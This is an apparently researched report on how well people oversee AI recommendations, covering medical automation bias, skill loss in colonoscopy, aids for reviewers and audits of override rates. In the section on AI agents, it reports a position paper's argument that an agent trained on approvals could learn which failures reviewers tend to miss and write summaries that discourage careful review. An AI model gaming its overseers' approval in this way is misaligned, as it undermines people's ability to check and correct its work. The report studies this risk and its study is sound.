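*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a much larger fall. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Each sound came with a visual trace and a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They edited its recommendations so that one was wrong in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and all ten in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

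Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Requiring an initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, and it also let the researchers measure unaided accuracy.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Joint accuracy | 81% | 58% |
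| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, so the sounds had not become harder. The most likely reason joint accuracy fell is that participants followed the incorrect advice.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. They must have changed between 10% and 21% of the AI's right recommendations to wrong answers, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants. Successful review requires joint accuracy to be higher than the AI's (J > a) and at least as high as that of unaided people (J ≥ h), standards that Schlicker and colleagues also propose. Joint accuracy did not meet both in any block.

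Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, joint accuracy there equals the catch rate. The catch rate of 58% compares well with radiologists' rates when reading mammograms. Yet only 12.5% of participants (six people) reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. The figure rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Many participants therefore repeatedly rejected wrong recommendations without concluding that the system was failing.

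The participants had seen enough cases to detect the decline if they had known the right answers. By the formula, someone who knew them would need only about nine cases to detect a fall from 90% to 60%, which is roughly the second block. But the participants received no feedback, so they could only compare the AI's judgement with their own. When the two differed, they could doubt either one. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though the answers were as good as before.

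Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence fell faster than trust. Initial confidence was significantly lower by the third block, and trust only by the fourth. They suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. The evidence for this is weak, as they acknowledge. Over the whole experiment, trust and confidence after the recommendation fell by almost the same amount, a little over a third of a point. Trust also varied much more from person to person than confidence did, which makes a fall of the same size harder to detect in trust.

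The researchers expected people who answered first to resist the wrong advice better, but in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. If the people who answered first had an unaided accuracy of 75%, for example, they gave up about three in ten of their right answers after seeing the AI's wrong one. The experiment doesn't establish that answering first does harm. Accuracy over the whole experiment did not differ significantly between the groups, and although the pattern across blocks differed significantly, a simple test on the published averages for the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09. The result does show that answering first gives little protection if people don't stand by their answers. Other trials of cognitive forcing have had better results.

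Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, but unaided accuracy stayed stable, which makes this less likely. Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the wrong recommendations in the last block and the mismatched traces. Real systems seldom go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower and smaller decline should be harder to notice, though a clinician on a ward would also have the patient in front of her and colleagues to ask.

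### Learning from patients who recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians went along with an AI's false classification of patients even though they saw the outcome of every decision. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

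The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

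| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. With those numbers, about 19 "high" patients and 14 "low" ones would recover. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was correct. She could have found the mistake only by comparing treated "high" patients with treated "low" ones.

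Even that comparison would not have been conclusive, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone often produces gaps of 15 percentage points. A careful physician could reasonably have remained unsure about the labels. The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, and both groups recovered at the same rate, which is enough evidence to rule out a drug as effective as they rated it. Vinas and colleagues attribute the error partly to an illusion of causality, in which a treatment seems to work because people often give it and patients often recover. Physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly.

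None of the groups saw unlabelled patients or labels from a human expert, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the physicians deferred to AI in particular. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not stress AI as the source of the labels. This suggests people defer to labels in general, much as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued about false information. The physicians also had only the label and the outcome to judge by, and no reason to think the AI was untested. Their opinion of its reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug.

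### Attention when mistakes are rare

Reviewers in real jobs work with systems for months, and they have little reason to look hard when a system is usually right. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Cachon that treats this as a problem of incentives. Workers put in less effort because they reason that a careful review will probably find nothing. As the AI improves, it costs the employer more to persuade them to review carefully.

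If an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each mistake they find, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile grows quickly as mistakes become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper check takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $2, and always finds the mistake if there is one. The bonus must then be at least $20 when 10% of recommendations are wrong, $67 when 3% are wrong and $400 when 0.5% are wrong. If a check finds only 40% of mistakes, each bonus must be two and a half times as large.

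A reviewer who responds to these incentives will check least when a very good system starts to fail. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive to an AI that rarely fails. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check. Drift undermines this advice, because the system may become weak at a task that its reviewers have learned to approve with little checking.

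In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which some forms of assistance gave people direct answers and others supported their deliberation. People who received direct answers tended to rely on the system more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is written for policymakers and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. The findings suggest that an agency could measure faster work for months while its staff became less likely to notice a failure.

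Beck and colleagues found no such effect of history in their emissions study, but the three values at the start, whether right or wrong, may be too few to form a habit. Checking was also the participants' whole task, whereas Spatola is concerned with systems that save people work.

People may also know that they are relying on AI too much and carry on. INSEAD Knowledge reports research in which chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as students whose access the system regulated. The students with unrestricted access were fully aware that they were over-relying on the AI, yet they used it more and more.

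As a reviewer relies more on a system, her override rate becomes harder to interpret. If she overrides 6% of recommendations in January and 2% in June, the model may have improved or she may have stopped checking them. If she has stopped checking, the model could be getting worse while the falling override rate makes it look better.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

A reviewer who pays full attention still needs the skill to recognise a wrong answer, and she may lose that skill if she stops practising. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the reviewer from the earlier examples still changes 3% of right recommendations but now catches only 30% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Joint accuracy falls from 91.3% to 83.6%. It would have fallen only to 85.6% if she had still caught 40%.

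Researchers at the MIT Media Lab looked for such a loss in people who used a chatbot to judge whether news items were fake. According to MIT Media Lab, 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with the chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without help. Conner-Simons reports in *Your brain on AI* that participants were at first 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. By the fourth week, they were 15% worse at identifying fake news without it than at the start, although about a quarter felt they had improved.

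The best-known evidence from professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and afterwards used it for only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

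The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but they could hardly have noticed the change themselves. Each performed an average of 34 unaided examinations in the later period, so the drop meant finding adenomas in about 8 patients instead of 10. By the formula above, one doctor would need about 330 examinations to detect the drop.

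The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou notes that the earlier and later patients differed, and that it is unclear whether the study assigned all the later patients at random to examinations without AI. The study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

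At least one difference between the patients counts against these doubts, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made the estimated decline slightly larger. On the other hand, Scimex reports a detection rate of only 25.3% for the examinations that used AI, which is below the unaided rate of 28.4% before the software arrived. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

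The fall may have had limited consequences for patients. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most for cancer, at practically the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). These are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest change.

A larger follow-up study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

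| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of that gain once they stopped.

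The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during months in which the doctors were also using AI, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it once doctors no longer had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, which would fit a change in how doctors look at the screen better than a loss of knowledge. They and Zhou both cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved around less when the software was on. The two studies also counted different things, and if doctors who are used to AI miss mainly tiny growths, a count of polyps above 5 millimetres would not show it.

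The Norwegian trial was also less able to detect a decline than its size suggests. Its design called for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula for comparing two such proportions gives about 1,380. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and their progress could have hidden a decline. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

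A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and that the others showed no significant change. Here too, gains from three years of ordinary practice could mask some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents the results as reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

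Together, the three colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely over the periods they cover, but they do not rule out a smaller or temporary one. All three tested doctors who had first worked without AI, not people who learned the job with AI from the start and have no earlier skill to return to.

### Approving the work of AI agents

A reviewer of an AI agent has to follow a series of actions instead of judging one recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this work wears down the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is for the rare occasions when she has to step in.

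Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. The person using an agent wants her own task finished, but she must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than she can read them, and repeatedly asks her for permission to continue. She starts to approve without reading, which they call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers, for example, come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. She also does less of the underlying work herself and gradually becomes less familiar with it.

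The paper then connects this to retraining. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work, a tired user's quick approvals enter the training data along with a careful user's. The next version may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because those win approval, and such summaries make careful review even less likely. The firm that retrained on its experts' assisted decisions had a similar problem, but its reviewers passed on their mistakes by accident, whereas an agent trained to win approval could learn which failures people tend to miss.

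In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations will not be enough, since a user too tired to check the agent's work may not check its explanation either. Some of their remedies, such as regular practice without AI, therefore address the person's working conditions rather than the software.

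The steps are plausible, but the paper presents no new data and describes the training loop only as a potential one. Much of its evidence on skill loss comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, or from users' own accounts of losing concentration. The colonoscopy results give mixed support to its claim about skill. Approval fatigue doesn't depend on skill loss, however, since a reviewer who has kept all her skills can still approve the fiftieth request without reading it.

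Long exposure to AI systems does not always make people worse at judging them. The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues did well after hours with their AI teammates, but the questions were hard for the AI too, so the players were often reminded that it could be wrong.

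## Which aids help reviewers challenge a recommendation

An organisation can try to improve review by changing what reviewers see or when they see it. It could warn them about mistakes, colour-code doubtful recommendations, show the evidence behind an answer, or hide the answer until they have given their own. It could also pay reviewers for accuracy, although this made no significant difference in the knapsack experiment.

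Almost anything that makes reviewers override more often will raise their catch rate, so a trial of an aid also needs to report false overrides. If the aid changes the catch rate by Δc and the false override rate by Δf, joint accuracy changes by

(1 − a)Δc − aΔf

If an aid raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points and the false override rate by one, joint accuracy rises by only 0.1 points with a 90% accurate model and falls by almost 0.7 points with a 97% accurate one.

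### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step before the reviewer can accept the model's recommendation, so that she first forms some view of the case herself. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others.

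Later results are less encouraging. Answering first gave physicians little protection in the heart-sound experiment, and in Glickman and Sharot's face task, people's first answers gradually took on the AI's bias.

The effect of requiring extra effort also seems to depend on whether the effort goes into accepting or rejecting advice. Buçinca and colleagues made it harder to accept advice without thinking. Beck and colleagues made it harder to reject advice by asking for a typed correction, and people then flagged fewer errors.

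The extra step takes time on every case, including those the model gets right. Suppose it takes one minute and raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points. Each additional error caught then takes 100 minutes of staff time with a 90% accurate model, and more than five and a half hours with a 97% accurate one.

### Warnings about mistakes

A warning takes much less time. Vicente and Matute tested two kinds of warning in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), using the tissue-sample task from their earlier study. Participants classified 60 samples with the help of a simulated AI, which was again always wrong about one kind of sample (10 of the 60). They then classified 25 samples alone.

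In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither statement. In the second, half of 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people, including a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table gives error rates. The column for right advice averages them across the five kinds of sample on which the AI was always correct.

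| Experiment | Message | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Errors on the AI's weak spot, later and alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29% | 1.0% | 19% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 1.6% | 7% |
| Second | None | 30% | 1.2% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Third | None | 35% | 0.8% | 24% |
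| Third | General warning | 32% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 3.0% | 6% |

The clearest result comes from the second experiment, in which the average participant who read the warning caught about 1.3 more of the 10 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrode only about 0.15 more of the 50 right ones. If those effects held elsewhere, the warning would raise joint accuracy with any model less than about 98% accurate. The samples were easy to check by eye, so the warning probably made some participants more careful, not just more willing to disagree.

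In the third experiment, the same warning hardly helped while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made far more errors on its weak spot than people without it, and the small difference between the two groups was not significant. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning made fewer errors than those who had not. The warned group no longer differed significantly from people who never had the AI, while the unwarned group still did, and Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced the bias people carried over from the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems.

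The first experiment leaves similar doubt about wording. The researchers recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate because only the "20% wrong" message produced a significant improvement over no message, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. But the two messages did not differ significantly in their effect. Students who read neither message made the most errors, even though their average estimate of the AI's error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true rate of 17%.

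None of the warnings significantly changed how people later classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never advised them. Vicente and Matute's paper also describes earlier work by Vered and colleagues, in which participants followed an AI's wrong advice even after being warned about its limitations and possible sources of error. All three of Vicente and Matute's experiments showed the warning once, at the start of a short session, whereas a clinician who saw the same message every morning might stop reading it.

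### A traffic light for each recommendation

A general warning doesn't help a reviewer choose which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific aid in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. As in the team's earlier trial, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, now version 5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This time both groups received the flawed advice, and one also received a "nudge", meaning a change to the screen that influences choices without restricting them.

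The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions. Each recommendation also came with a numerical rating and a coloured light, both based on three language models' average confidence in it. According to the trial's registry entry, published under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

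An invented example shows why this could work better than a warning. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a red light appears on 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. About 31% of the recommendations with a red light are then wrong, compared with about 3% of the rest. A reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the 260 cases with a red light, but she would also have a reason to look less closely at the other 740, which include 20 wrong recommendations.

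Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the earlier trial. If it lowered scores by a similar amount in this trial, the nudge prevented about half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over flawed and sound recommendations, so it doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors without also rejecting more good advice. If the nudge didn't change scores on the three sound recommendations, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it also made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores on the sound ones by 4 points, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 19. Physicians received both the accuracy figure and the light or neither, so the trial also can't separate their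 effects.

The light may be less useful for mistakes a model makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors, and other language models may recognise an inserted error more easily than one they would also have made. If all three models were confident in the same mistake, the light would be green and could mislead the physician in the same way that Gor and colleagues' trivia teams were misled.

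The registry entry describes a single session of about 75 minutes for every physician, so those who spent longer on a red case had less time for other cases. A hospital would also have to collect three confidence ratings for every recommendation.

### Evidence with and without the AI's judgement

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that reviewers can spot faulty reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), a widely cited early test by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was right, and did not make them more accurate. Explanations with this effect reduce both false overrides and the catch rate.

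*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation separately. Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence, took the most common judgement, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that judgement as the confidence score.

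The assistant was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The assistant's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on these 280 sentences. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
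|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Judgement only | Higher | No significant change |
| Judgement and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Lower |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

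Showing people all the information helped them most when the AI was right but harmed them most when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Only the group given search results and quotations, whose overall accuracy was 73.3%, did significantly better than people working alone. That group also did better than the one shown the AI's judgement and confidence, which is the relevant comparison for an organisation whose staff currently see a recommendation and a score.

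The improvement when the AI was right may be closer to five points than eight. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 69.3% for people working alone, but the two figures in the first row of the table imply about 67%.

Quotations may help even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. But people who saw only search results and quotations had no recommendation to override, so they drew the conclusion themselves. An organisation that copied this design would have to hide the AI's answer, and some managers would then question whether the AI was worth buying.

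Jain and colleagues used the AI's own judgement whenever its confidence was above 62% and asked people about the rest, which avoided hiding most answers. With quotations and several people voting on each sentence, this raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people voted without the AI's help. Some of the difference may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

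Judging by the published percentages, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. This division of work would leave about 125 of those errors unchecked because they were above the threshold. People with quotations took about four minutes per sentence, so rating each of the 280 sentences below the threshold once would take about 19 hours, and a vote on each would take several times as long.

### Two answers, or smaller questions

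A designer can show people two AI answers instead of hiding the AI's answer, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The model, GPT-5-mini, added a short explanation to each answer. On 122 questions where it had low confidence, people working alone got 28.4% right, the model got 37.7%, and people who saw its two answers got 38.3%.

Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right (about eight more correct answers) and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong (about four more). The second increase was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people relied too much on the model. They also observed that people fixed on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Unlike the full explanations in the fact-checking study, the aid did not make people less accurate when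 the model was wrong.

The same study tested whether people could help with parts of a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, and people answered the ones on which its confidence was below 80%, which were about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers into a final one. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard exam questions and 10 points on questions that required a web search. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, but the low-confidence set included only about 15 of them.

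Splitting the question into smaller ones also did not help people spot deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening, not about the AI's behavior.

The benefit of delegation did not depend on whether the model's own answer was right. The researchers attribute this to people working without seeing the model's answers. But according to the paper's description of the method, participants saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions. If they did, something else must explain the result. Perhaps answers to smaller questions are easier to check for mistakes. Delegation also gives the final decision to the model, so it would not suit an organisation that needs a person to decide.

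### Aids against group bias

The aids above are meant to help people find wrong answers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an aid meant to make decisions fairer. They asked 48 people with no legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was towards an ethnic group.

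The profiles came from real criminal records in Florida, but the researchers changed them so that each criminal history appeared equally often for Black and white people and for men and women. Criminal history therefore could not explain any difference in how participants treated the groups.

Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Most of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced by design. A participant could have become fairer by following the advice without looking at the chart. A better test of the chart is to compare balanced advice with and without it, and Daish and colleagues report that adding the chart improved fairness only marginally.

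The researchers also generated the bias figures in the charts at random, with equal numbers of high and low ones, so the charts did not describe a real model. The experiment can test how people react to being told that an AI is biased, but not whether an accurate chart would help them correct a biased AI. Testing that would require advice that actually favours one group, as in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

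In that experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The University of Washington reports that this reduced bias by about 13%. The paper describes the effect as participants being more likely to choose candidates who go against stereotypes about race and status. Choosing those candidates did not always mean resisting the AI, because its advice sometimes favoured them. The experiment also had no wrong recommendations to catch.

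### Comparing the aids

The table shows the change in each rate, with a dash where the main results do not report the effect separately. Of the changes given as numbers, only those of 8 points or more were statistically significant.

| Aid | Sample and task | Catch rate | False overrides | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | 199 people making decisions with AI advice | Rose | – | An extra step in every case |
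| "20% wrong" message | 123 students classifying samples | +16 points | +0.6 points | One sentence, read once |
| General warning | 198 and 165 people classifying samples | +13 and +3 points | +0.3 and +0.4 points | A short message, read once |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians diagnosing six cases | – | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | About 72 people per group checking facts | +2.5 points | −8 points | About four minutes per sentence in total |
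| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | About 72 people per group checking facts | Fell | −15 points | – |
| Top two answers | Members of the public answering 122 hard questions | +5.3 points | −17.4 points | – |
| Delegated subtasks | Members of the public answering 122 hard questions | – | – | About two small questions per item |
| Bias chart | 48 people deciding on parole | – | – | – |
| Implicit association test | 528 people choosing job candidates | Not measured | Not measured | One test before starting |

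The rows use different comparisons. The warning experiments compare people who all saw the AI's recommendations, so they measure what the warning added. The fact-checking and top-two studies compare people who had the aid with people who had no AI help. For people without help, a "false override" is a mistake on a question that the AI would have got right. The 17.4-point reduction therefore doesn't mean that reviewers who already see one recommendation would improve that much by seeing two.

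Warnings come closest to raising the catch rate without increasing false overrides. They take little effort to add, so they are worth trying even though the general warning had a clear effect in only one of its two experiments. Quotations mainly reduced mistakes on sentences that the AI got right, so they would best suit an organisation whose main problem is that staff reject good advice.

The best aid may also change as reviewers gain experience. Jain and colleagues ran another round after many participants had practised, and people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's full output, with its judgement and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone. An organisation that tests an aid only on new staff could therefore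 make its experienced reviewers less accurate.

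## How organisations check the model and the reviewer together

The aids described so far help a reviewer with individual cases. A hospital or benefits office also needs to know how many wrong recommendations its reviewers miss overall, and it can't rely on those same reviewers to notice them. The table lists five other ways to check.

| Check | What staff do | What it can detect | What defeats it |
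|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Plant wrong recommendations among the real ones | A low catch rate | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones |
| Override rates | Count overrides by reviewer and by group | Sudden changes and unequal treatment | Small numbers, or reviewers who override to meet a target |
| Blind second review | Have someone else decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision | Errors that the model and the first reviewer both made | A second reviewer with the same blind spots |
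| Cases without AI | Hide the recommendation in a random share of cases | Whether advice improves decisions, and whether skills are fading | Too few cases, or habits carried over from advised cases |
| Drift alarms | Track inputs and outcomes over time | Missing data, a changed population or falling accuracy | Late or distorted outcomes |

### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, staff take old cases with known answers, attach wrong recommendations and slip them into the reviewers' queue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, recommends tracking the catch rate on such cases over time. Seeding also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking for errors. If a model is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer sees about five errors in 1,000 recommendations, and adding 20 planted errors would raise that to about 25.

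If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. That range is too wide to distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 70%. The test should also include some old cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Small samples are a bigger problem when the hospital compares groups. Suppose 25 planted errors concern women and 25 concern men, and reviewers catch 17 in one group and 13 in the other. The gap is 16 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about −11 to +43. If the true gap were 16 points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The hospital would need about 146 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

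Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range of undetectable differences a "no-power zone". He proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect for a given group size, which is about 38 points with 25 cases per group. A hospital that reported "no difference between men and women" after such a test would be overstating its evidence, because the test could miss any smaller disparity.

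The catch rate also depends on which kinds of error are planted. Participants in the emissions study caught some kinds far more often than others, so a manager could raise or lower the rate by changing the mix. Copying errors that the model has made would be fairer, but it leaves out the kinds nobody has found yet. The hospital must also withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

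Counting overrides costs almost nothing because the software already records them. The count is hard to interpret, though, as two invented benefits offices show.

| Per 1,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 12 | 12 |
| Right ones overridden | 8 | 8 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Catch rate | 80% | 12% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 3 | 88 |

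Office A has a good model and careful reviewers. Office B has a much worse model, and its reviewers accept nearly everything. At each office, reviewers override 2% of recommendations and are right in 60% of those cases, so an auditor who examined every override would find no difference between the offices. The audit would miss the 88 wrong recommendations that Office B's reviewers accepted.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate. This would expose the problem at Office B, where reviewers override 2% of recommendations although 10% are wrong. The paper also claims that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. That goes too far, because a reviewer who handled 50 cases at Office A would have a 47% chance of never seeing a wrong recommendation. Matching rates are also weak evidence that reviewers are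 catching errors. If Office B's reviewers overrode a random 10% of recommendations, they would match the error rate, but in every 1,000 cases they would correct about 10 mistakes and overturn about 90 correct recommendations.

Published figures from clinics usually lack the context needed to interpret them. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, only four of which reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%. A rate of 38% could mean that the alerts were poor or that clinicians ignored good ones.

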